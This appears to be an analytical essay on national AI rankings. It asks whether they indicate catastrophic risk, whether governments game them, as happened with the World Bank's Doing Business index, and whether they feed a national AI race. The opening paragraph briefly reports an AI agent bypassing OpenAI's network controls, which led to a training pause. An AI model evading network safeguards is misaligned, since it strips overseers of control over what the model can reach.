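OpenAI's response is evidence on the other side. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it halted training of its most capable models after an agent got around its network controls, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI did pause, despite having weakened its promise to do so, but only after something had gone wrong, and a catastrophe might not leave time for a pause.

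These cases don't show that American laboratories are more accident-prone than others. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their accidents, and a laboratory that didn't disclose a similar accident would look safer.

### From the premises to the conclusion

Even if all three premises are true as tendencies, it does not follow that a high score goes with greater catastrophic risk. If scores have a correlation of 0.6 with frontier activity, and frontier activity has a correlation of 0.6 with risk, the correlation between scores and risk could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It could be negative if other factors that raise scores, such as good universities and effective administration, also reduce risk.

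The conclusion that a high score goes with greater catastrophic risk is most plausible for a few countries. The United States and China lead Stanford's ranking, together have seven of the nine companies, and probably create more catastrophic risk from AI than Estonia or Portugal. A list of frontier developers would support the same conclusion, so the score adds little, and below the top few places it may not indicate risk at all.

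A correlation would also not show what causes the risk. A government that publishes its first AI strategy gains 4.4 points in Stanford's 2024 edition, but publishing a strategy does not involve training any models. If the same government attracts a frontier developer, the score and the risk may both rise because of the developer. The score would then be a sign of the risk, and could be a cause only if the government had invited the developer in order to climb the ranking.

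### Vibrancy and responsible AI

Levy Yeyati finds that Stanford's scores agree closely with Tortoise's but have a correlation of −0.44 with the Global Index on Responsible AI. That index covers 138 countries and measures how far governments and others protect human rights when they use AI. Countries with more AI activity therefore tend to get lower marks for responsible AI, which seems at first to be direct evidence that high scorers are less responsible.

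The correlation compares two sets of scores, neither of which measures how likely a disaster is, so it is not evidence about catastrophe. An index based on human rights covers issues such as discrimination and government accountability. A government could protect its citizens from biased algorithms and still let a company train a model that helps to design pathogens, while a country whose government neglects civil rights could have no frontier developer.

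Levy Yeyati's correlation of −0.44 is imprecise because it rests on few countries. He used only those that both indices cover, which can't be more than the 36 in Stanford's tool. With 36 countries, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.67 to −0.13. The relationship would explain only 19% of the variation in the scores. Levy Yeyati also urges caution in comparing correlations from samples of different sizes.

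A single country can also have a large effect on the correlation. His data give the United States 75.47 points on Stanford's index and China, in second place, 35.27. The United States also ranks fifth on responsible AI, just behind the United Kingdom, while India ranks 25th and China 32nd. For the five countries whose scores he prints, including Estonia, the correlation is +0.21, so the negative result must come from countries he doesn't list.

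The paper also contains errors. A footnote cites as evidence of bias that Stanford's tool covers no Latin American country, but the tool covers Brazil and Mexico. Levy Yeyati's own regression estimates a Latin American effect on Stanford's scores, which would be impossible without data from the region. His appendix lists the United States as 17th in Stanford's ranking, although the score beside it is more than twice China's. The correlation may still be right, but these errors are a reason to check the data before relying on it.

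### A national score for AI safety

A better comparison would use a national score for AI safety. The closest is the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which covers 40 countries and has six pillars, including national safety institutions, laws, research and planning for existential risks. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, introduces it as a way for countries to recognise their shortcomings.

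The United States ranks first for safety with 76.0 points, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Eight of the top ten countries in Stanford's 2024 edition are also in the top ten for safety, while India ranks 15th and the United Arab Emirates ranks 19th. Among Stanford's top ten, the correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.43. With only ten countries this could easily be chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the result for responsible AI.

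This is weaker evidence against the third premise than it first appears. The countries with the most AI activity also seem to do the most about safety, but the index does not measure whether their readiness is sufficient. A large research sector also raises a country's score, because the index gives points for safety papers and patents. China and the United States together produced more than half of the papers.

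The problem is clearest in the existential risk pillar. Government planning makes up 60% of the pillar, and every country scores zero on that part because the team found no government with a strategy. The other 40% is based on the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for six companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The United States therefore gets some credit for Anthropic's D+, while a country with no frontier developer apparently gets none. Denmark has the world's highest score on Oxford Insights' Resilience pillar but ranks 37th of 40 in this index.

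The team also found that only 17 of the 40 countries had laws or official frameworks related to AI safety, and that most of the laws dealt with cybersecurity and information security. This supports the third premise, though it describes the situation in February 2025. The index does score danger directly in one respect, since a country loses points for recorded AI safety incidents.

Yi Zeng and another team also publish a broader index of AI governance, the *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). According to Levy Yeyati, China leads with 70.1 points and the United States follows with 69.9. One of the index's four pillars measures a country's level of AI development, so a high total can reflect capability as well as governance. Neither index estimates the risk that a country creates.

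### A precedent from public health

In public health, researchers could compare a ranking with a real disaster. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reports an average score of 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5.

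COVID-19 began to spread within months, and the United States went on to report more cases and deaths than any other country. Larger countries tend to report more deaths, so researchers compared death rates instead. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of deaths up to July 2020, found a correlation of 0.31 between a country's index score and its deaths per million, so countries rated as better prepared seemed to be doing slightly worse.

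A later study, Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022), found that the correlation between scores and death rates reversed during the pandemic in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

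Better data had a similar effect. Countries with good health systems test more people and record more of their deaths, and they tend to have older populations, which are more vulnerable to the virus. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both and holds national income constant. The table shows the change in the death rate 300 days after a country's first case associated with each 10% increase in the index score.

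| Death rate | Change for each 10% increase in the index | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
| Corrected for missing deaths | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

The final result is at the edge of statistical significance, so it modestly supports the index. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, also conclude that the apparent failure was largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and the earlier arrival of the virus in highly developed countries.

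The GHS Index's makers never claimed that ranking first meant a country was safe. Their reply, *The U.S. and COVID-19*, said that no country was fully prepared and that every country had important gaps. According to NTI, three experts involved in the index later wrote in a medical journal that the American response was "suboptimal" despite "robust capabilities". A country can have laboratories, plans and trained staff and still use them badly. The same could happen with AI if a government had a capable safety institute but ignored its warnings.

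The comparison is limited because the health index concerns how well a country handles an outbreak, while the argument about AI concerns how much danger a country creates for others. Researchers could also test the health index against millions of deaths, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Incident reports are the nearest substitute, but they share the flaw that misled researchers in 2020. A country with a free press and companies that disclose their accidents would record more incidents, and so appear more dangerous, than a country where companies conceal them.

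## Whether governments change policy to climb the rankings

Even if a high score is a poor guide to danger, a ranking could add to catastrophic risk by changing what governments do. A minister who wants a better rank might fund a data centre that the country would not otherwise have built. Sociologists call this reactivity, the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone measures them.

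The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea in a study of American law schools, which U.S. News & World Report ranks every year. They described two mechanisms. The first is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the best applicants believe the ranking and choose higher-ranked schools, which then do even better. The second is commensuration, in which a ranking turns different qualities into one number, so a school with an unusual purpose looks worse than the leader. Both could happen with AI rankings. If investors trust a ranking and put their money into the top countries, those countries gain points for investment the following year.

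*Rating the Rankings* (Contexts, 2009) adds that competition for rank leads schools to spend heavily on improving their ranking statistics, whether or not education benefits. A law school could improve its teaching, for example, or it could take money from teaching to fund scholarships for applicants with high test scores.

### How a ranking puts pressure on a state

The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons study global performance indicators, which rate or rank countries in order to influence them. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons 2019) applies their theory of these indicators to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. The Bank had no authority over most business regulation, but it could publish a comparison that others could use to press governments to improve.

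A low rank can bring pressure from voters and local businesses, who learn that a neighbouring country does better, and from the opposition, which blames the government. A low score for construction permits, for example, also reflects badly on the officials who issue them. Investors may use the rank as a shortcut when deciding where to invest. Aid can also depend on the scores, since the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the World Bank's indicators to choose recipients.

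A finance minister who expects investors to care about a ranking has a reason to try to raise their country's position in it, even if investors don't care.

### What Doing Business rewarded

The World Bank put the first data for its index of business regulation online in 2002, listed the best and worst performers in 2005, and ranked all the countries it covered from 2006. The index measured things like how long it took to start a company and what it cost to enforce a contract. With few exceptions, countries scored higher when these procedures took less time or money, whatever the regulation was meant to protect. Unions and the International Labour Organization objected that this ignored the effects on workers, and the Bank eventually removed the labour indicators. Critics of AI rankings make a similar complaint about compute.

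The World Bank wanted governments to react to its Doing Business index. Its staff wrote in a 2005 report that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". The index received 65% of the online media mentions that Doshi and colleagues counted for it and seven rivals between 2010 and 2017. Some of those rivals also used Doing Business data, so one reform could lift a country in several rankings. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists the Global Competitiveness Index as one of the rivals that used the data.

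### Evidence that governments targeted the index

Doshi and colleagues searched the English-language press of 2016 and found 51 stories, covering 26 countries, in which senior officials discussed the index. Officials from half of the countries publicly committed to a specific rank. Indonesia aimed to rise from 109th to 40th, and Russia from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. The stories show that some governments took the index seriously, but not how many ignored it, because the search found only officials who mentioned it.

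By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues compared them with the rest.

| | Countries with a committee | Countries without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year, 2007–2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank, 2007–2014 | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The difference in the last row suggests that governments with committees chose reforms the index rewarded. A government that deregulated only because it believed in deregulation might make many reforms, but it would have no obvious reason to gain more places from each one. However, the Bank's list doesn't give the committees' start dates, so some governments may have set theirs up after they began to climb.

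The researchers also tested whether reforms sped up once the Bank ranked every country in 2006. They tracked the number of procedures, days, costs and minimum capital needed to start a business in 134 countries. All four were lower after 2006 than the previous year's figures and economic conditions would predict. After the researchers accounted for the existing downward trend, only costs and the number of procedures were still lower than expected, by about 5% and 2% respectively, and both results were significant only at the 10% level.

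This is modest evidence because the ranking began for all countries in the same year, leaving no unranked group for comparison. Any other worldwide change in 2006 could have had the same effect. But the Bank had already published data and partial lists, which would make a sudden change hard to find even if rankings mattered a lot.

An experiment by Doshi and colleagues gives clearer evidence on investors. They described an unnamed country to 150 American investment professionals, giving everyone the same four economic figures. They told one group that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, told another that it ranked 130th, and gave a third no rank. The participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

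| Comparison | Difference in average rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked 30th against ranked 130th | +1.13 | 0.001 |
| No rank against ranked 130th | +0.98 | 0.002 |
| Ranked 30th against no rank | +0.15 | 0.68 |

A bad rank put investors off, but a good one brought no clear advantage over having no rank. Governments may therefore lose more from a low rank than they gain from a high one. But the effect of a bad rank is less certain than the table suggests, because the difference between no rank and 130th shrinks to 0.59 (p = 0.10) when the researchers control for the investors' backgrounds. Real investors also have far more information than four figures and a rank.

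In a separate experiment, the researchers told Indian citizens that India ranked 130th and varied the rank they gave for China. Participants considered India's rank more important when they were told that China ranked high.

### India's climb

India is the study's most detailed case. As an opposition candidate, Narendra Modi criticised the country's low rank. After becoming prime minister in 2014, he set a target of 50th place, later raised to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, a government department produced 46 proposals that closely matched the Bank's indicators. The government adopted many of them and cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also ranked India's states against a 98-point plan and lobbied the Bank for better scores.

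India later rose 30 places in one year and entered the top 100. Modi celebrated with a major speech, although economic growth had recently fallen to a three-year low.

Doshi and colleagues think that Modi would have been a reformer anyway, but that the index influenced which reforms he chose. An AI ranking could similarly steer a government that already wants to spend money on AI towards whatever the ranking counts.

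The reforms also didn't necessarily help businesses as much as the scores implied. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison between the Bank's figures, which were based on formal rules, and surveys of companies. Companies in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in higher-ranked ones. A government could therefore climb the rankings by changing the law without changing much in practice.

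### Altered data and the end of Doing Business

Governments that care about a ranking also have a reason to pressure its maker. By January 2018, critics were accusing the World Bank of changing the method behind its Doing Business index for political reasons. In 2020, the Bank suspended the index because of irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

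The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in September 2021 after an outside law firm concluded that senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's score in the 2018 edition. The changes kept China in 78th place instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the alleged pressure, rejected the findings about her.

The affair shows how far reactivity can go, but Doing Business probably had more influence than any AI ranking does now. It dominated its field, while AI rankings disagree so much that a government can often choose one that places it high. The World Bank also lends money and helped governments plan reforms. Doing Business mostly measured rules and procedures that a government could change by decree, but no government can order its researchers to produce more notable models.

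### Saudi Arabia's target and its rise

Saudi Arabia has set rank targets for both business regulation and AI. In 2006, King Abdullah said he wanted the country to be in the top ten of Doing Business by 2010. According to Levy Yeyati, the national strategy for data and AI aims for the "top 15 countries globally in AI" and the top ten of the Open Data Index. The government launched the strategy in October 2020, though he dates it to 2024. The AI target, as he quotes it, doesn't name a ranking, so the government could choose the one that suits it best.

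Saudi Arabia rose from 31st to 14th in Tortoise's 2024 index, passing its target. The target was set before the rise, which is consistent with the target having driven it, but three other explanations need checking.

The effect of wider coverage is the easiest to assess. Adding countries to a list, as Tortoise did that year, can push a country down but not up, unless the newcomers change how the scores are rescaled, as the giant did in the Ruritania example. A rise from the middle of 62 countries to the top sixth of 83 is therefore more impressive than a 17-place rise in a list that hadn't grown.

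Better government strategy is unlikely to explain Saudi Arabia's gain. The country ranked first for government strategy in 2024, but Middle East AI News reports that it had also ranked first the year before. The measure also carried little weight, at least in the previous edition, when commercial activity counted for six times as much. Saudi Arabia ranked seventh for commercial activity, ahead of France, Germany and South Korea. Business and investment are therefore a more plausible source of the gain, though confirming this would require the 2023 commercial score.

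Tortoise's new indicators are the hardest explanation for Saudi Arabia's rise to rule out. If they favoured countries with large state-backed AI projects, Saudi Arabia could have climbed without doing anything new. Tortoise could settle the question by recalculating the 2023 ranking of the same 62 countries with the 2024 indicators.

Saudi Arabia's worst result was in talent, where it ranked 60th. In the week before the index came out, it launched a programme to teach one million citizens basic AI and data skills. The low rank may have been one motive, but Saudi Arabia also wants its economy to depend less on oil, which gives it good reasons to train people regardless of its rank.

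### Egypt's rise in the Oxford Insights ranking

Ministers also use AI rankings as evidence that their policies work. When Egypt rose from 65th to 51st in Oxford Insights' 2025 ranking, its communications minister, Amr Talaat, credited the government's policies, including its second national AI strategy, released early that year. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, Egypt scored a perfect 100 for Policy Capacity, as did the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia.

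Policy probably helped Egypt's ranking. The published scores suggest that the Policy Capacity pillar has a weight of 10%, so it contributed 10 of Egypt's 57.5 points. If Egypt had scored 50 on that pillar, its total would have been 52.5, below that of Peru, which ranks 60th with 56.52.

But the new method may also have helped Egypt climb. Oxford Insights had replaced the index's pillars that year, and Egypt gained 14 places although its total score rose by only 1.9 points. Six of the ten leading countries in the Middle East and Africa did not improve their scores, which could easily happen when an index changes what it measures.

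Egypt's 51st place may not have lasted, since it apparently comes from the December version of the ranking, which Oxford Insights later corrected. In the corrected version, Uruguay is 55th with 58.47 points. If Egypt's score stayed at 57.5, it would have dropped to between 56th and 59th.

Egypt's strategy also has targets that don't depend on other countries, such as having more than 250 AI companies and 30,000 AI professionals by 2030. Every country could meet targets like these at the same time, which isn't possible with a target of ranking in the top 15.

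### "Invest for the index"

Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index", spending money on what raises their ranking instead of what their citizens need. He names published strategies, patents and showcase institutions as typical results. Some of his examples are much stronger than others.

Saudi Arabia is the best of these examples because the target is in an official document. He first writes that the United Arab Emirates hired leading specialists to climb the innovation tables, but later says it hired them for this "among other reasons". A government that wanted a strong AI industry would hire the same people even if no rankings existed.

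His European example is weaker. He suggests that good results in the IMF's index and in the AGILE index of AI governance reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI through its AI Act. But the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the IMF introduced its index only in 2024. The IMF's index can't have prompted the proposal, though it might have encouraged later work on the law.

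Brazil and Chile are evidence that governments don't always choose policies to climb the rankings. Levy Yeyati notes that both countries worked on ethics and rights in AI, although this did little for their position in the main rankings.

In a footnote, Levy Yeyati writes that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in rankings such as Oxford Insights', even when they had almost no budget to carry them out. He calls this evidence anecdotal and doesn't name the countries. Iida and colleagues also find that many places lack dedicated funding for AI. This fits his account, but governments also publish unfunded strategies in fields that nobody ranks.

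The evidence that governments "invest for the index" is therefore mostly anecdotal, though the precedent of Doing Business makes the claim plausible. Levy Yeyati also has an interest in the argument, since he proposes his own index as the remedy. Researchers could test the claim better by comparing how AI policy changed in the 21 countries that Tortoise first ranked in 2024 and in similar countries that it still left out. The unranked countries would provide the comparison group that the study of Doing Business lacked.

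### Oxford Insights as an adviser

Oxford Insights wants governments to act on its results. Iida and colleagues write that governments look to its framework for practical recommendations, and that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use its index as a benchmark. This is the company's own description of its influence, and the company has a commercial reason to present its work as important.

The company also works with governments directly. Its chief executive writes in the report that it was a "privilege" to support many of them as they explored what AI could do for their policies. Some governments it advises may therefore also appear in its ranking. Two of the six members of the index's advisory council work on national AI programmes, one in Bangladesh and one in Singapore.

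Having the same organization rank governments and advise them has advantages. People who have helped a ministry introduce AI know which measurements are meaningful in practice, and a government with a poor score may need someone to explain how to improve. But the arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because clients would like a higher rank, and advice on AI policy can easily become advice on raising the score. The World Bank had a similar double role. Its Doing Business team received more than 160 queries from countries between November 2013 and October 2014, and a separate team helped governments choose reforms.

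Oxford Insights' conflict of interest is not evidence of bias, and the company may keep its clients' interests out of the scores. If it published a list of its government clients beside the ranking, outsiders could check whether those clients rise faster than other countries.

Advice from Oxford Insights could also make AI safer. Its ranking gives points for monitoring new risks to national security, so it might advise a government that wants to climb to start monitoring them. Spain rose from 31st to 13th in the 2025 edition and launched a national AI safety regulator that year. The ranking's new method may account for part of the rise, and nothing suggests that Spain set up the regulator to improve its rank, but its case shows that a country can add safeguards and still rise.

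### What climbing changes

Suppose that governments do change policy to climb. The effect on frontier AI then depends on how they go about it.

| Way to climb | Where it can earn points | Likely effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an AI strategy | Stanford, Oxford Insights, Tortoise | None by itself |
| Put government services online | Oxford Insights | Almost none |
| Hire AI specialists from abroad | Stanford, Tortoise | Depends on the work they leave and take up |
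| Subsidise AI data centres | Oxford Insights, Tortoise | Faster development if frontier developers use them |
| Prepare for AI's security risks | Oxford Insights | Possibly safer development |

The easiest ways for a government to climb the rankings tend to matter least for frontier AI. For example, a country earns several points in Stanford's tool just for having a national AI strategy. If governments climb mainly by publishing documents, they waste some effort but hardly speed up frontier development. Gaming of this kind therefore weakens the argument that rankings accelerate AI.

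This could change as more countries publish strategies. Once every country has one, the indicator no longer distinguishes between them, and governments that still want to climb must gain points on other indicators. Some of these, such as computing power and investment, are more closely related to frontier AI.

Several governments are already spending on compute. The United Kingdom plans to expand its public AI computing clusters at least twentyfold by 2030, and Saudi Arabia has launched HUMAIN, a company meant to cover everything from infrastructure to AI applications, through its sovereign wealth fund. Iida and colleagues link the Saudi project to the wish for AI sovereignty, meaning less dependence on other countries' technology. Governments may welcome a higher rank as a side effect, but a desire for sovereignty or economic growth would be enough to explain these projects.

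Most of the countries with the strongest reason to climb do not build frontier AI. The United States leads most of the main rankings and can only keep its place in those. Doshi and colleagues expected Doing Business to put the most pressure on emerging economies in the middle of the ranking. In the AI rankings, most countries in the middle have no frontier developer.

These countries can still contribute to frontier development by hosting data centres for foreign companies. Whether subsidising those data centres increases the world's computing power depends on what is scarce. If developers can't get enough electricity or permission to build at home, a new site abroad may let them train larger models sooner. If they can't get enough chips, the subsidy mostly moves chips from one country to another, and the host rises in the rankings while total training stays about the same.

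## How rankings support the idea of a national AI race

A ranking can matter even in countries whose governments aren't trying to climb it. If it leads voters and politicians to see AI as a race between nations, they may accept less caution at home.

### Race narrative, race and competition

The race narrative describes AI as a contest between nations in which being first decides the outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

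People can believe they are in a national AI race without being in one. The World Spirit Sock Puppet blog post *AI as a Trojan horse race* distinguishes many people building AI very fast from going fast being each player's best selfish move. Suppose two companies hurry because each expects the other to. If the finished system would probably kill everyone, neither gains by finishing first, and each would do better to slow down whatever the other does.

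Most technologies involve ordinary competition. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no part of American car policy aims to win a "car race" against China. A country that starts making electric cars two years late loses sales but can still build a good industry. Nuclear weapons in the Second World War came closer to a real race, because a short period as the only nuclear power was enough for the United States to win the war.

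Whether AI resembles cars or the bomb depends on how much a country gains by being first. An article in Lawfare argues that an early leader can't easily keep its market, because AI products don't become much more useful as more people use them. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which could turn a small lead into a decisive one. They still oppose racing, because a rival might win, the contest might start a war, or humans might lose control of the resulting AI. This disagreement is about what future systems will be able to do, so a ranking based on last year's papers and investments can't settle it.

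### What race talk can do by itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examine the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. The risks they name include an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their work to explain how rhetoric could have these effects. Once people think of AI as a race, ethical considerations look like "impediments", and developers may drop them.

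Suppose a parliament is debating a rule that requires three months of outside testing before a company releases a powerful model. Members would normally weigh the delay against the harm that testing might prevent. If they believe a rival country is two months behind, they see the same delay as losing the race, whatever the tests might find.

Opponents of regulation have used this argument. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

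Talk of a race can also influence the rival. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Claims of a race could therefore become true even if they were false at first.

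The evidence for these effects is thin. The Shanghai remark is a single anecdote, and the website shows that lobbyists expected the argument to work but not whether it changed any votes. Some of the critics are also not independent of each other, since Transformer's article draws on research co-authored by Ó hÉigeartaigh.

### From a table to a headline

Tortoise advertised its ranking in the language of a race. In the launch text for the 2024 edition, reprinted by Security Informed, Tortoise promised to reveal "which countries are pioneering the global AI race". Alexi Mostrous, an editor at Tortoise, said the index showed "who's winning in AI, who's losing, and why". This language may be only marketing, since it doesn't affect the scoring method, but many more people will read a launch text than a list of 122 indicators.

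Stanford's researchers are more careful. Fattorini and colleagues compare the United States and China in a separate section, which they justify by citing popular discussion of a "geopolitical race" between the two. Here the narrative influenced the ranking, because commentators were already talking about a race when the team chose which countries to compare. The team then describes the results in similar terms, writing that the United States "overtook" China in 2018 and had "pulled ahead" by 2023. In Stanford HAI's announcement, the section on China is titled "China in Second, But Falling Behind".

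The claim that first place decides the outcome is essential to the race narrative. Neither Stanford text makes this claim, but journalists can add it. Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up*, which covers Stanford's 2025 edition, describes the highest-scoring countries as "setting the standards that others must follow". The scores hardly fit the headline, because the American lead over China grew from 30 points in the 2024 edition to 42 in the 2025 edition, though changes to the indicators may explain part of the increase.

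Rankings also support the idea of a national race by adding up companies by country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all raise the American score, although they compete with one another for customers and researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage describing the race between the United States and China as largely "a fiction" and the real race as one among mostly American companies. Readers can't see that race in a national table. Governments do need national figures to make national policy, as index makers can reply, but the format still makes countries look like the competitors.

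Chatham House (2023), a British research institute, goes further and claims that some indexes "actively encourage a race-like approach to AI policy", but it doesn't say which ones. Tortoise's 2024 launch text would fit the description better than Stanford's paper or the IMF's index.

### Race talk that needed no ranking

Much of the race narrative developed independently of rankings. Transformer's history of it in the United States begins in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described AI as a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that regulation could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world" (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty,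 Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

All this happened before Tortoise launched its index in 2019 and well before the IMF's index and Stanford's default ranking appeared in 2024. The rankings therefore can't have started the narrative, though they may have spread it or made it last.

Transformer attributes the race narrative's success mainly to technology companies, defence contractors and investors, some of whom stood to gain contracts or looser rules, and doesn't mention rankings. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". People with that much money and access to politicians can promote the narrative without rankings.

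A ranking can even weaken the case for a national AI race. Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Stanford's figures for 2023 show almost nine times as much private investment in the United States as in China. The two claims may be compatible if Wang meant military or government spending, but anyone who saw both would at least ask what he was counting. Stanford's team had this kind of use in mind when it said it wanted to ground such narratives in fact.

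Researchers could test the effect of rankings by showing one group Stanford's table and another group the same national figures in alphabetical order without ranks, then asking both whether they would support a safety rule that delayed new models. In the experiment on India's business ranking, people cared more about India's rank after hearing that China ranked high, which suggests that a rival's position matters. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI.

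### How knowing a rival's strength can increase danger

A ranking also gives people information about their rivals, which could be dangerous even if nobody used the word "race". *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the paper usually cited on this point, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its result in the race is:

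result = capability − safety

The team with the best result builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

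Suppose that Team A has a capability of 1.0, Team B has 0.8, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all of this. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its result is 0.4. B can win with a safety level just below 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4. Letting A win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B chooses the lower safety level.

A therefore lowers its safety level to 0.4, which raises its result to 0.6. To win now, B would have to go below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2. Letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so B no longer has a reason to undercut A. The leader ends up with a 60% chance of disaster because its rival is close behind. In general:

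leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.5 instead of 0.2, A could take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, in which each team knows only its own capability or no team knows any capability, even its own. The model draws capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

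| Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, the danger rises when teams learn their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When teams know every team's capability, even strong teams take risks if they are closely matched, which happens more often than every team being weak. In the third row, where enmity is lower and skill matters little, knowing about rivals makes the race safer. The race is never more dangerous when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, than in the other two cases.

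These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. For instance, the model doesn't include governments, and teams in it can't win by luck.

### Whether a ranking tells anyone anything new

AI companies learn almost nothing about their rivals from national rankings. They can test a competitor's model on the day it comes out, while Stanford's figures are nearly a year old when they are published. A developer deciding whether to skip a month of safety testing would be unlikely to consult a national ranking.

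Ministers and voters are more likely to learn something from a ranking, because few of them can judge how good a Chinese language model is, but anyone can understand second place. A ranking can also affect people who already know the facts, by showing them that others know too. A minister who sees her country slip knows that the opposition, the press and foreign governments have seen the same table, and may feel that she has to respond.

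If the model applies to rankings at all, it therefore applies through governments, which can loosen or tighten the rules for developers. But the closest competition in Stanford's table is among countries in the middle, most of which have no frontier developer whose safety rules they could loosen.

### When information makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best result always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck with a quantity they call decisiveness. The lower decisiveness is, the less a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, has a 77% chance if it is 6, and is nearly certain to win if it is 50.

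When decisiveness is low, cutting corners raises the chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. States that discover they are far apart also compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is safer when all states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, this reverses at a decisiveness of about 6.

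Nobody has measured the decisiveness of AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when progress is predictable, as when a new technology is a new version of an existing one. For at least a decade, AI developers have steadily improved performance by using more data and computing power, which suggests that decisiveness is fairly high. If so, AI may be one of the exceptions where knowing more about rivals is dangerous.

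Historical examples suggest that accurate public information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built its own missiles quickly in response. By 1961, it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. An accurate public count might have slowed the build-up. But the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 was a true and very public demonstration of progress. President Eisenhower then made the delayed American satellite programme a priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

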